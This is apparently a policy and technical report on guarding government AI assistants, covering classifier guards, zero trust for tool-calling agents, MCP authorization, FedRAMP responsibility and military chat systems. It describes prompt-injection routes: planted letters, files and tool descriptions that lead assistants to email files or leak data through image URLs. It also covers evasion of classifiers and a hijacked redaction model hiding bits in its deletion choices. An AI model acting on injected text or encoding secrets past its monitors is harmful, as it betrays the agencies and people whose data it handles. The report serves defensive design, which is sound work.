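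*SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large* (Sariçiçek and Dener, 2026) reported better results on diplomatic documents, with the classification marks removed so that a model couldn't read off the answer. Its specialised classifier was 96% accurate on 9,005 leaked cables and 92% accurate on 24,706 historical records. Three small open-weight language models trained for the same task reached 64% at most. Much stronger language models now exist, so the gap may not hold for them. Still, a classifier has an advantage in a guard because it returns only a category and can't add words to the document.

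### 10,000 documents a day

Suppose 10,000 documents reach a guard and 0.5% of them contain something that must not cross. A model detects 98% of those documents and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones.

| | Violation | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model holds | 49 | 199 | 248 |
| Model passes | 1 | 9,751 | 9,752 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 98% of the documents correctly, but a filter that passed everything would classify 99.5% correctly. An agency should therefore ask vendors for the share of violations the model misses and the share of clean documents it holds, rather than for overall accuracy.

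About one violation a day gets through, and only about one in five held documents contains a violation. An officer who finds nothing wrong with most held documents may start clearing them too quickly.

We now add the officer and assume that she misses 5% of the violations in the documents she reads, that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and that she takes three minutes per document.

| Arrangement | Officers' time per day | Violations released per day |
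|---|---|---|
| Officer reads everything, no model | 500 hours | 2.5 |
| Officer reads only what the model holds | 12 hours | about 3.5 |
| Officer reads only what the model passes, and authors must fix the rest | 488 hours | 0.05 |

The second arrangement saves nearly all the labour but releases more violations than using no model, because the officer still misses 5% of the 49 held violations and the one the model missed is released unread. In the third arrangement, a document must pass both the model and the officer, which is much safer but saves only 12 hours.

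The third arrangement also delays 199 clean documents a day, and their authors will want a way to appeal. If one officer can clear a held document and misses violations as often as before, the total returns to 2.5. She may miss fewer if the model shows her the suspicious passage. Requiring two officers to clear a held document would be safer.

### Text written to get past the filter

The 98% detection rate applies to documents by honest authors who make mistakes. An insider who wants to get a document through the guard can choose words that the model is likely to miss. Sariçiçek and Dener cite a study in which small character changes cut one neural classifier's accuracy to 55%, while a method that included spelling correction still had an F1 score above 90%.

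A document can also contain a prompt injection aimed at the general language model that is filtering it. An insider could write the instructions. An outsider might also get past both the assistant and the guard's model with one planted article, if it hijacks an assistant on the Secret network and makes it put the instructions in a draft along with the secret.

An insider can see which of his documents the guard holds and use that to refine his next attempt. But unlike the grants office, the agency knows who submitted each document and can count the holds. It should investigate an employee who keeps resubmitting the same material with small changes. A patient insider could still hide a few failed attempts among the 199 false alarms.

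### Removing text without rewriting it

A redaction model that returns a clean version of the document can change the meaning or add information. For example, it might replace "a vessel" with the ship's name, taken from the classification guide, or drop the word "unconfirmed". If an attacker has hijacked the model, it could also encode a secret in its choice of words. However, rewriting tends to destroy messages that an author has hidden in the wording.

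In a safer design, the model can only list the numbers of the paragraphs to remove. Ordinary code then replaces each of those paragraphs with the same marker and checks that the rest of the text matches the original exactly.

The model's choice of which paragraphs to delete can still carry information. In a document with 40 paragraphs, the model can choose among 2⁴⁰ sets of deletions, enough to encode 40 bits, and a unit's location takes only 36. An officer might notice odd deletions, but not if each looks like ordinary caution. Deleting a paragraph can also mislead readers, for example if the paragraph corrected an earlier claim. If the document is short or leaking the secret would do serious harm, holding the whole document is better because a hold reveals almost nothing.

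### Why a model should only hold or remove

These problems suggest a rule for guards. A model may hold a document or remove part of it, but may never release one, and ordinary filters and a person must also approve every release. Using ∧ for "and", the rule is

release = format check ∧ keyword check ∧ model ∧ officer

An attacker who fully controls the model can help a document cross only by making the model pass it. The document must still pass the format check, the keyword check and the officer's review, which made up the guard before the agency added the model. Code should treat any answer other than a plain "pass" as a hold, so that an unclear answer can't release a document.

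The argument depends on the officer working as carefully as before. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023), a Sandia National Laboratories study, 14 participants judged the classification of 24 paragraphs about a weapon system. When a machine-learning model wrongly suggested "unclassified" and displayed the terms behind its suggestion, participants were 25% less accurate on classified text than with no suggestion. A wrong suggestion without those terms caused no significant drop.

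Correct suggestions improved accuracy. In a second experiment, with seven participants and full-length documents, correct suggestions also cut the time spent on classified documents by 42%. But participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. The experiments are too small to establish how large these effects would be in a release office, but they do show a risk that reviewers will confidently accept a wrong "unclassified" suggestion, which is the mistake the release officer is there to catch.

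The agency can reduce this risk by having the officer decide before the model runs, so she never sees it pass a document. She might still relax because she knows another check follows. The agency can measure this by slipping test documents with known violations into her queue and tracking how many she catches.

A hijacked or faulty model can still hold back everything, including an urgent warning to an ally. Someone therefore needs the authority to override the model, and the agency should log each override and review it afterwards.

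The rule's main weakness is that officers must still read everything the model passes, which gives up most of the labour saving. If they stop, the model is in practice releasing documents. The State Department accepted this for old cables when the model was confident, and checked a sample of its decisions. On a live Secret network, where authors may be trying to get something out, checking a sample would find many violations only after the documents had left.

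### Redundant filters under AC-4(27)

AC-4(27) requires redundant and independent filters for each type of data that crosses between security domains. NIST considers filters independent if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. Its example is two image filters built on different vendors' libraries. No baseline includes this enhancement, so an agency has to add it.

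Two language models from different companies could meet that definition and still fail on the same documents. Both were probably trained on much of the same public text, and the agency may have trained both on the same reviewers' decisions. If the classification guide omits the ship's sailing date, neither model will have instructions to flag it.

The effect on the 10,000 documents is easy to work out. Let c be the chance that the second model also passes a violation that the first has passed. The number that gets past both each day is

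50 × 0.02 × c = c

If the models' mistakes are unrelated, c is 0.02 and one violation gets past both every 50 days. If they share half their mistakes, c is 0.5 and one gets past both every two days. With unrelated mistakes, adding the second model would also raise the number of clean documents held from 199 to about 394.

An assessor can estimate c only from violations that the first model misses, and even 1,000 test documents with violations would yield only about 20 such misses. A value estimated from ordinary documents also wouldn't apply to an insider who writes one text to fool both models. Attacks that beat one model have a fair chance of beating another, as shown in the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues.

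A model and a keyword list are more independent because they fail for different reasons. An instruction that hijacks the model doesn't affect the list, which will still stop a code name. But the list won't stop the newsletter about the ship, so the model is the only one of the two that can catch that kind of violation. Only the officer provides a second check on meaning, and an assessor should not find AC-4(27) satisfied for free text without her or something equally different from the model. For messages with fixed fields, two short programs from different vendors can meet the requirement without any model.

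## Zero trust architecture applied to tool-calling agents

A guard checks documents that pass between two networks. The grants assistant does most of its work inside one network, where it opens files and sends mail without crossing that boundary. Zero trust is a security approach that does not trust users or software just because they are inside a network.

### What zero trust means

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each access request on a network that the agency treats as already compromised. A laptop does not get access just because it is in the agency's building or the agency owns it.

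*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207) compares the area behind a security checkpoint to an airport boarding area, where everyone counts as trusted after passing through one checkpoint. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource to keep the trusted area behind it small.

The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which issues any token and instructs the enforcement point.

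The engine uses the requester's identity, the state of the device, the rules for the resource and reports of current attacks. It may require every condition to hold, or add up a weighted score and compare it with a threshold. It can evaluate each request alone or in light of recent history. For example, if a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, an engine that tracks history can raise an alert when she passes 100.

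The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Reference Architecture* (2022) divides zero trust into seven pillars: users, devices, applications and workloads, data, networks and environments, automation and orchestration, and visibility and analytics. The user pillar includes non-person entities, so it covers an agent's account.

NIST defines zero trust in terms of per-request access decisions, but one of its later principles grants access per session and accepts a check made "sometime recently". That is reasonable for a person, whose purpose seldom changes within a few minutes, but an agent's behaviour can change between two calls because it has read a letter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance from the US, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, is stricter and calls for central policy decision points "for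 each action".

### How it differs from least privilege and flow control

AC-6 determines which rights the assistant has, and a zero trust system checks those rights along with the other information available at the time of each request. Suppose the officer and the assistant may both read the file on application 117. If the officer's laptop then misses a security update, the policy engine can deny a request for the file that it allowed the day before, although nobody's rights have changed.

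Flow control under AC-4 depends on where information came from. A zero trust system can verify the officer, the assistant and the laptop on every request and still have no record that a stranger wrote the text the assistant just read.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the officer asks the assistant to email a summary of application 117 to her supervisor. In a zero trust design, the call might go like this:

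1. The model writes a tool call with the recipient, subject and body. The software sends it to a gateway, which is the enforcement point. The assistant has no other route to the mail server.
2. The gateway checks the assistant's certificate and the record showing that the officer delegated this work to it.
3. The gateway asks the policy engine whether this assistant, acting for this officer on this device, may send mail to this address now.
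4. The engine applies the agency's rules and logs its answer. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator issues a short-lived token for the mail service.
5. The gateway attaches the token and forwards the call to the mail server.
6. The gateway logs the call. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends recording the exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result, which lets an investigator detect later changes.

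If the gateway sees every call and its code is small enough to analyse, it can serve as a reference monitor.

Checking every call prevents what the Australian Cyber Security Centre calls a stale "allow" decision. In its example, an agent that sorts support tickets gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that access decision after an attacker takes over one of its components. The attacker uses the approval to reach account functions and then neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

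A design like this needs the policy engine to be running. Rose and colleagues warn that an outage there could stop a whole organization from working.

### The Model Context Protocol

Most new assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A client inside the assistant's software turns the model's request into a standard message, and an MCP server runs the matching tool. The NSA calls the protocol the de facto standard. Products that support it include ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

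MCP's authorization scheme builds on OAuth. Since June 2025, an MCP server has acted as a resource server, which accepts tokens from a separate authorization server. The client must also name the server for which it wants a token, so that a malicious server can't obtain one, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list. The November 2025 revision, according to its change list, lets a client request further rights when it needs them, so an assistant can start with few.

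A larger revision followed in July 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, servers under this revision validate and process each request independently. This suits zero trust because a server that keeps no session cannot rely on an earlier approval.

Two other features work against short-lived access. The foundation notes that agents may continue long after the user has left, which makes refresh tokens important. A refresh token lets software obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so a hijacked agent that holds one can keep its access after any single token expires. Since June 2026, an organization's identity system can also grant access to every approved server when the user logs in, according to a developer's blog post, *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (rohitraj.tech, 2026). This gives an agency one central list of approved tools, but an assistant that needs only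 the calendar would also have access to the payment system unless the gateway applies narrower rules.

The protocol leaves much of its security to whoever builds with it. The NSA lists these weaknesses:

- Authorization is optional, and many servers check no identity at all.
- The core specification doesn't require tokens to expire or say how to revoke them.
- A server that a user has already approved can often change what it does without asking again.
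- Developers decide what to log, and many log little or nothing.

In one demonstration that the NSA cites, a user had connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a separate malicious server. The malicious server's tool description manipulated the assistant into exposing the user's messages from the trusted server. Tool descriptions in a context window are therefore untrusted text, like letters and web pages, unless the agency wrote them or has reviewed them and locked their wording.

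The NSA published its list in May, before the July revision, so an agency should check each point against the version it runs. The revision doesn't add authorization to a server whose developer left it out.

### A valid request made for a bad reason

Suppose the agency lets the assistant read any file in the grants office and send mail to any address it has on record for an applicant. Officers sometimes send one applicant's file to another applicant when the two share a project. The assistant follows instructions injected in a letter from applicant 212 and emails him the file on application 117.

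| The policy engine asks | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is this the agency's assistant? | Yes, its certificate is valid |
| For whom is it acting? | A grants officer who has signed in |
| Is the device in order? | Yes, patched and owned by the agency |
| May they read file 117? | Yes |
| May they write to this address? | Yes, it is on record |
| Is the time or place unusual? | No |

The engine allows the call. It can receive exactly the same inputs for an email the officer wanted and an email the letter prompted, and any rule based on those inputs must then allow both or refuse both. Checking more often doesn't help, since each check uses the same inputs.

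Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach. They also warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing tasks on the attacker's behalf, though they were referring to security administration tools.

An engine that keeps a record of past requests would catch a crude attack. But if the assistant normally opens 25 files a day and the engine raises an alarm above 100, an attacker can add 75 a day, or 1,500 in 20 working days, without setting it off. An attacker who wants only file 117 needs just one email. The alarm threshold is also hard to set for an agent, because its normal work varies with what people ask of it.

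The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives an example of each kind of confused deputy. In one, an insider gets a patching agent to clear the firewall logs. A policy check that included the insider's identity would refuse this request. In the other, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No identity check would have revealed that the attacker was behind the payments.

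### Inputs that would close the gap

The engine needs information that differs between the two emails. Three additions would supply it.

| Added input | What the engine learns about the email to applicant 212 | Who has built it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | A stranger's letter was in the context when the model chose the call | CaMeL, FIDES and SPA | False or harmful content in a permitted action |
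| Task intent | The officer asked only for a summary of new letters | Progent, with rules for each task | Harm within the task she set |
| Past calls | The assistant read outside mail, then a file, then tried to send | FIDES and similar agents, as a running label on the context | Steps split across sessions, unless labels persist |

Source labels alone lead to label creep, but combining them with task intent gives a better rule:

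permit = within rights ∧ (trusted context ∨ named in the officer's request)

Here ∨ means "or". If the officer asks the assistant to send file 117 to applicant 212, the call goes ahead even after the assistant has read his letter. If the request appears only in the letter, the software blocks the call. After an open-ended request such as "deal with today's mail", the assistant would still have to ask her about each message that followed the letter.

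Ordinary software has to supply these inputs, because a hijacked model could claim that the officer had requested the email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions", which leaves the judgment to the model. It also suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, but the same letter could hijack both agents.

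CaMeL, FIDES, SPA and Progent run their checks in the software around the agent, while an agency's policy engine serves many applications. To use their labels, the engine would have to receive them with each query and be able to verify them, for example through a signature from software that the agency controls. The NSA describes a current risk of MCP components passing tasks to one another without validating the tasks' origin, scope or intent.

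NIST's project on agent identity covers MCP and OAuth. Its May 2026 slides included the aim of tracking the provenance of user prompts and data sources "to support risk and policy decisions", but presented no working system yet.

### Federal guidance on zero trust and agents

NIST is deciding how much zero trust to put into its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to applying its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Commenters asked for a more consistent treatment of zero trust. In May, NIST said it preferred to write zero trust into selected parts of the framework rather than defer the subject or add a short section on it. In its slides, NIST also asked what special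 considerations agents bring to zero trust, and suggested short-lived tokens and data provenance among the relevant concepts. Of these two, only provenance bears on the valid-request problem.

The joint guidance on agents restricts their use more than their design. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. A grants assistant that handles applicants' financial records goes beyond that advice. The guidance doesn't forbid an agency to run one, but an authorizing official who approves it should be able to explain why.

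The Department of Defense's 2022 zero trust strategy set a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027, for reaching a "target level" of zero trust. The strategy and the reference architecture both predate MCP. A military organization could probably reach the target with a policy engine that has no information about what prompted an agent's call.

Incident guidance has a related gap. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* is an opinion piece by a co-founder of Mitiga, a security company with an interest in the subject. He points out that the October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA cover monitoring of the model, the software around it, the host and the network, but not of the identities and tokens through which an agent acts. He recommends relying on logs kept by the system that receives the request, which the agent can't reach.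 He also warns that organizations typically keep such logs for 90 days, while Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. An agency investigating a prompt injection would need the same records, although these incidents weren't prompt injections.

### Gateways and the companies that sell them

At the October conference that MeriTalk covered, Fernandez of Fortinet Federal said, "You can't expect the model to protect itself." He recommended a gateway outside the model that monitors inputs and outputs and can cut off access. Judson Walker of Versa Networks wanted policy controlled centrally and enforced close to the protected systems. Both companies sell network security products, so they had a commercial reason to give this advice, but it agrees with NIST's architecture and the joint guidance.

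Agencies should separate two functions that vendors may sell as one gateway: ordinary code that refuses forbidden recipients, and a scanner for injected instructions, which has the weaknesses of any such filter. The NSA describes security proxies that understand MCP as "limited and still maturing" and advises caution in using them with sensitive data. It also recommends an ordinary outgoing proxy that permits only listed addresses. Agencies can already buy and test such proxies, but the proxy needs to follow forwarding services to their final destination, or it will have the flaw exploited in EchoLeak.

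Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who doubted that people could approve every step, told the conference that restricted privileges and continuous monitoring would let agents do the work and report back. Fernandez wanted the employees responsible for an agent to have a "kill switch". Both ideas depend on someone noticing that the agent has gone wrong, which is hard to do when the right assistant sends an email on behalf of a signed-in officer to an address on record.

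## Who is responsible for prompt injection in an authorized cloud service

When the grants assistant emailed file 117 to applicant 212, the agency ran every component that could have blocked the email. Agencies often buy an assistant as a cloud service instead. A company runs the software that assembles the prompt, executes tool calls and displays answers, and it may get the model from a second company. The agency still has to authorize the assistant, and an agency official accepts the risk.

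### Control inheritance

An agency that uses a cloud service inherits some of the controls in its baseline from the provider, such as the locks and guards at the data centre. It shares others, as when the provider builds the login system and the agency decides who gets an account. It carries out the rest itself, including training its own staff.

Several organizations can share responsibility for a cloud service's controls. Procore's *Shared Responsibility Model* covers construction software that Procore runs for government customers on Amazon's government cloud. Procore inherits the infrastructure controls from Amazon. The customer authorizes users, sets up multi-factor login and audits the accounts.

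Providers record this division in a customer responsibility matrix. The matrix works well for accounts and machines, but AC-4 is harder to divide because it does not specify the flow policy. The provider defines a policy for its service, and the agency defines one for its own system. A flow that begins in the agency's files and leaves through the provider's software can fall outside both policies.

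### FedRAMP in late 2026

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration, lets many agencies rely on one security review of a cloud service. In June 2026 it issued consolidated rules that become mandatory on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP now calls its decision a certification, while an agency's decision to use the service is still an authorization.

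Providers can take two routes to FedRAMP authorization. The older, Rev5, is based on a list of SP 800-53 controls, and FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. The newer, FedRAMP 20x, was a pilot until June. It relies on key security indicators, short statements of results the provider must achieve and keep demonstrating. *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that providers are largely expected to define and justify their own methods.

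Four classes replace the old impact levels. FedRAMP (2026) sets these requirements for each:

| Class | Earlier level | AC-4 and AC-6 in the Rev5 list | AC-6(8) in the Rev5 list | Automated checks per indicator under 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pilot use | No Rev5 route | No Rev5 route | Optional |
| B | Low | No | No | One, recommended |
| C | Moderate | Yes | No | At least two |
| D | High | Yes | Yes | At least four |

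The Rev5 lists have 11 access control items for Class B and 43 for Class C. A grants assistant that reads controlled unclassified information needs Class C or D. Only Class D includes AC-6(8), which limits software's privileges, so Class D is stricter on this point than NIST's high baseline.

Under 20x, one indicator requires the provider to ensure that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) links this indicator to AC-4 and AC-6 and, since 13 October, to AC-6(8). A second indicator requires the provider to use logical networking to enforce traffic flow controls. Copilot would probably have met both during EchoLeak, because it stayed within the victim's permissions and the data left through approved connections.

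FedRAMP has also given some AI services priority since August 2025. The route is for conversational assistants that federal workers use routinely, and FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions for it:

- features such as single sign-on and role-based access
- a guarantee that customer data stays separate
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
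- a place on the government's main purchasing schedule
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of the five covers what the model does with hostile text. The first service on the list was ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI planned to take through 20x at the Low level by early November 2025. FedRAMP then opened a Moderate-level pilot to prioritized AI services and others, and granted the pilot's first authorizations on 6 March 2026.

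### The Department of Defense's impact levels

The Department of Defense starts from FedRAMP's review and adds its own requirements in a cloud computing security requirements guide. The Defense Information Systems Agency gives a service a provisional authorization at one of four levels. The military organization that wants to use the service must then authorize its own system.

| Level | Data the service may hold | Connection |
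|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified information that needs little protection | Internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, through the department's gateways |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet, on infrastructure separate from non-federal customers |
| IL6 | Information up to Secret | SIPRNet |

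Versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have cleared IL5, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported.

A higher authorization level limits where stolen data can be sent, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow malicious instructions in a letter.

The Defense Department's impact levels predate the term "prompt injection", and they grade data and hosting. The October practices on agents that deviate from their intended behavior, which the National Security Agency helped write, exclude injections. On the civilian side, neither FedRAMP's indicators nor its page on AI priority names prompt injection. FedRAMP has 15 sets of rules for a Class C service, and judging by their titles, none is about AI.

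FedRAMP's vulnerability rules are broad enough to cover prompt injection, because they require a provider to look for every kind of weakness in its service, including those never listed in the public vulnerability catalogue where EchoLeak appeared.

### Who does what for an assistant

The table applies FedRAMP's rules and the usual division of responsibility between provider and customer to an assistant involving four parties. An empty cell means the party has little or no influence.

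| | Model developer | Cloud provider | Agency | User | Does a FedRAMP rule assign it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's resistance to injection | Trains the model | Chooses the model | Chooses the product | | **No** |
| Injection filters | May supply one | Runs them | Turns on any options | | Partly, as input validation from Class C |
| Links and images in answers | | Decides what may load | Uses any setting on offer | Decides whether to click | Only within the cloud service |
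| Connectors to other software | | Builds them | Chooses which to allow | Signs in to them | Partly, as documentation of third-party services |
| Tool permissions | | Offers the settings | Sets them | Approves actions | Yes, from Class C |
| Labels showing where text came from | | Would have to preserve them | Would have to apply them | | **No** |
| Logs | | Records activity | Reviews its own accounts | | Yes |
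| Incident reporting | Tells the provider, if their contract requires it | Reports to FedRAMP and affected agencies | Follows its own procedures | Reports odd behaviour | Yes |

No FedRAMP rule assigns the responsibilities in the two bold rows to anyone. FedRAMP certifies a cloud service, so a developer that only supplies the model has no direct duty under the program. The provider must account for the model as a third-party resource. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), it documents how and why it uses each such resource and what it does to reduce the potential impact on federal data. It could meet that rule without measuring how often the model follows instructions in hostile text. When the developer sells its own assistant, as OpenAI does, the first two columns describe the same company, but the rule is the same.

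No one is assigned responsibility for source labels, because AC-4(1), the enhancement that bases flow decisions on labels, is not in the Rev5 list for any class. An agency that labelled its files carefully would gain nothing if the provider's software dropped the labels when loading the files into the context window.

The row for links and images also has a gap. According to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), FedRAMP doesn't cover software that a provider delivers for installation on agency machines and doesn't fully manage, such as application clients and mobile apps. If an installed app loads the image that carries the data out, that part of the product may have had no FedRAMP review.

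Responsibility is clearest for incident reporting. A provider must report any incident that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, which includes data theft by prompt injection. The deadline for the first report, which helps only if someone notices the theft, is 15 minutes for the more serious incidents in a Class D service and one business day for the mildest in Class A or B, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

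A flaw that nobody has exploited is a vulnerability, which has longer deadlines. For a flaw that is reachable from the internet and likely to be exploited, FedRAMP recommends that Class A providers reduce the impact within 4 to 96 days, depending on severity. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak.

### A planted file and an approved domain

Suppose a contractor with write access to the agency's document store saves a file containing hidden instructions. A grants officer asks the provider's assistant a question, and its search returns the file. The model follows the instructions and puts a passage from a confidential review into an image URL. The officer's browser requests the image from a domain on the provider's approved list, and a service at that domain forwards the request to the contractor's server.

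The agency's flow policy lets the assistant read the document store and lets officers' browsers contact the provider. The provider's policy keeps each customer's data separate and lets answers load images only from approved domains. The software enforced both policies, so two assessors could each mark AC-4 as satisfied.

The AC-4 control that failed is nonetheless the provider's, because the approved list is a flow policy and the provider wrote it. The agency could not have caught the request at its own network boundary, because its proxy would have seen only traffic to a domain that the product needs, and the forwarding took place inside the provider's cloud. Microsoft likewise fixed EchoLeak on its own servers.

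The agency failed earlier, when it let a contractor write to a folder that the assistant searches for officers with access to confidential reviews. Who may write to the folder is a matter for AC-3 and AC-6. The agency would also have failed AC-4 if it had a policy of keeping contractors' text away from confidential files, but the baseline does not require one.

The agency would share the blame for data leaking through an outside image if the provider offered a setting to block such images and explained its purpose in the secure configuration guide, but the agency left it off. In a May preview of its rules for agencies, FedRAMP (2026) required them to review each provider's guide and set the relevant options.

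An official who read the certification package beforehand would probably not have seen the problem. The package includes a security decision record, in which the provider explains how it follows each rule or what risk results from not following it. Its AC-4 entry would have accurately described the separation of customers and the approved list. The provider would have had to document its use of the forwarding service if another company ran it, but in EchoLeak the service was Microsoft's own.

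Automated checks under 20x would not have helped much, because they compare the running configuration with the one the provider intended, and the provider intended to approve that domain. Six months of clean results, which Class C requires a provider to supply, would have shown only that nobody had changed the list.

Independent penetration testing and red team exercises, both on the Rev5 list for Class C, are the tests most likely to find a prompt injection route. The list also includes analysis of outgoing traffic for covert exfiltration. Whether a tester gives the assistant a hostile document depends on how the provider and the tester define the exercise.

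After certification, the provider must also send agencies a quarterly report listing the vulnerabilities it has accepted. A provider that can't stop its model from following hostile text could say so in that report. The agency's official could then copy the entry into the system's list of known weaknesses.

### Three views of who should answer

*AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that AI companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models. He was talking about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which attackers could use to break into systems. His statement puts a duty on developers to limit what their models can do for an attacker, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when an attacker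 uses prompt injection in a letter to take over an agency's assistant.

Model developers also have some responsibility for prompt injection, since only they can train a model to resist more attacks. But no model in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described resisted every attack, so a developer can't promise that none will succeed.

Cloud providers place responsibility on the customer. Microsoft, for example, warns defence contractors that they still have to implement and maintain many controls themselves when they use the cloud. For an assistant, that means the agency decides which folders it searches, which connectors it uses and which actions need approval. Holding the agency responsible is fair for tool permissions, which it controls, but not for how answers are rendered, because the provider decides what content may load.

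The third view is that certification covers a model's hosting but not its behaviour. FedRAMP's 2024 draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* states that the program doesn't certify "the nature or quality" of what a service does. Containment AI's *FedRAMP AI Governance Gap*, which appears to be a vendor's blog post, claims more broadly that FedRAMP doesn't govern how an AI service behaves while it runs.

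What a reviewer looks at before certification is a poor guide to what the provider owes afterwards. An assistant that sends a file to a stranger has a security problem, unlike one that merely writes poor summaries. OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, the 2024 memorandum behind the current program, describes FedRAMP's main purpose as helping agencies choose services with appropriate safeguards for the information they process. The vulnerability rules of June 2026 fit that purpose because they require a provider to verify that its service operates as documented.

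Under the May preview, an agency may not add security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need. An agency that wanted every provider to pass an injection test would need such a finding. But it may always ask for clarification, such as which approved domains will fetch an address that someone else supplies, and whether an administrator can stop the assistant's answers from loading anything.

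## NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and GenAI.mil: how military chat systems were secured

The Air Force built NIPRGPT and the Army built CamoGPT before the Department of Defense offered its staff commercial assistants. Both systems gave people a chat window on a military network in 2024, and at first they could do little beyond answering questions. Their successor, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models that can use web searches, and it lets staff build their own agents.

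### NIPRGPT

The Air Force built NIPRGPT on Dark Saber, a software platform from its research laboratory. The laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* describes the system as "an experimental bridge" for use while the Air Force explored industry's products. NIPRGPT ran on NIPRNet, the Defense Department's unclassified network, and the other services could use it.

According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), NIPRGPT users logged in with multifactor authentication backed by digital certificates. The software encrypted each workspace, logged every interaction and kept uploaded documents private unless their owner shared them. The model could answer from those documents through retrieval-augmented generation.

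The Air Force authorized NIPRGPT at Impact Level 5 under SP 800-53 and the rules for national security systems, which allowed users to enter controlled unclassified information (CUI). Users could not enter personal information, health records or export-controlled data, although much of that is also CUI. The NIPRGPT FAQ refers users to the terms of use for these limits and makes them responsible for handling data properly. It mentions no software that checked uploads for forbidden data. Without such software, an assessor checking AC-4 would have found that the flow policy relied on users to comply.

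The FAQ doesn't name the models either. An Air Force spokesperson described NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools that industry integrated with the laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*.

### CamoGPT

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center started work on CamoGPT in autumn 2023 and first deployed it in spring 2024. According to Comanse (2025, *Army Intelligence*), a team of about eight people hosted published models from Meta, Google and Mistral. Because the team ran the models itself, no outside provider could replace a model after an assessor had tested it.

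CamoGPT ran on NIPRNet at Impact Level 5 and on SIPRNet, the Secret network, at Impact Level 6. The Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024) listed file upload, retrieval, saved chats, folders and preset prompts as features of both pilots. It warned that both were experimental and told users to review all output.

By August 2025 CamoGPT had 75,000 users. It had no internet access, though Comanse reported that the Army wanted to add it.

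### Why the Army blocked NIPRGPT

On 17 April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks. Gabriel Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the decision was his. An Army survey had found soldiers using experimental chatbots in ways that he thought put Army data at risk. He also thought NIPRGPT's many disclaimers left users unsure what they could enter, and he wanted records that the Army could produce under freedom of information law. He expected the free service to cost money eventually.

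Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, was more direct about security, saying in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that the security posture "wasn't where we felt comfortable" for personal information and, in a few cases, sensitive contract data. The Air Force's rules already barred personal information, so the Army presumably doubted that users were obeying them. Air Force officials declined to comment on the block.

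Both Army officials were worried about what soldiers put into the system. Neither cited prompt injection, which depends on what an outsider puts into a file.

NIPRGPT was still authorized when the Army blocked it. Pentagon policy encourages organizations to accept each other's authorizations but lets them refuse, because each official accepts risk only for his or her own network.

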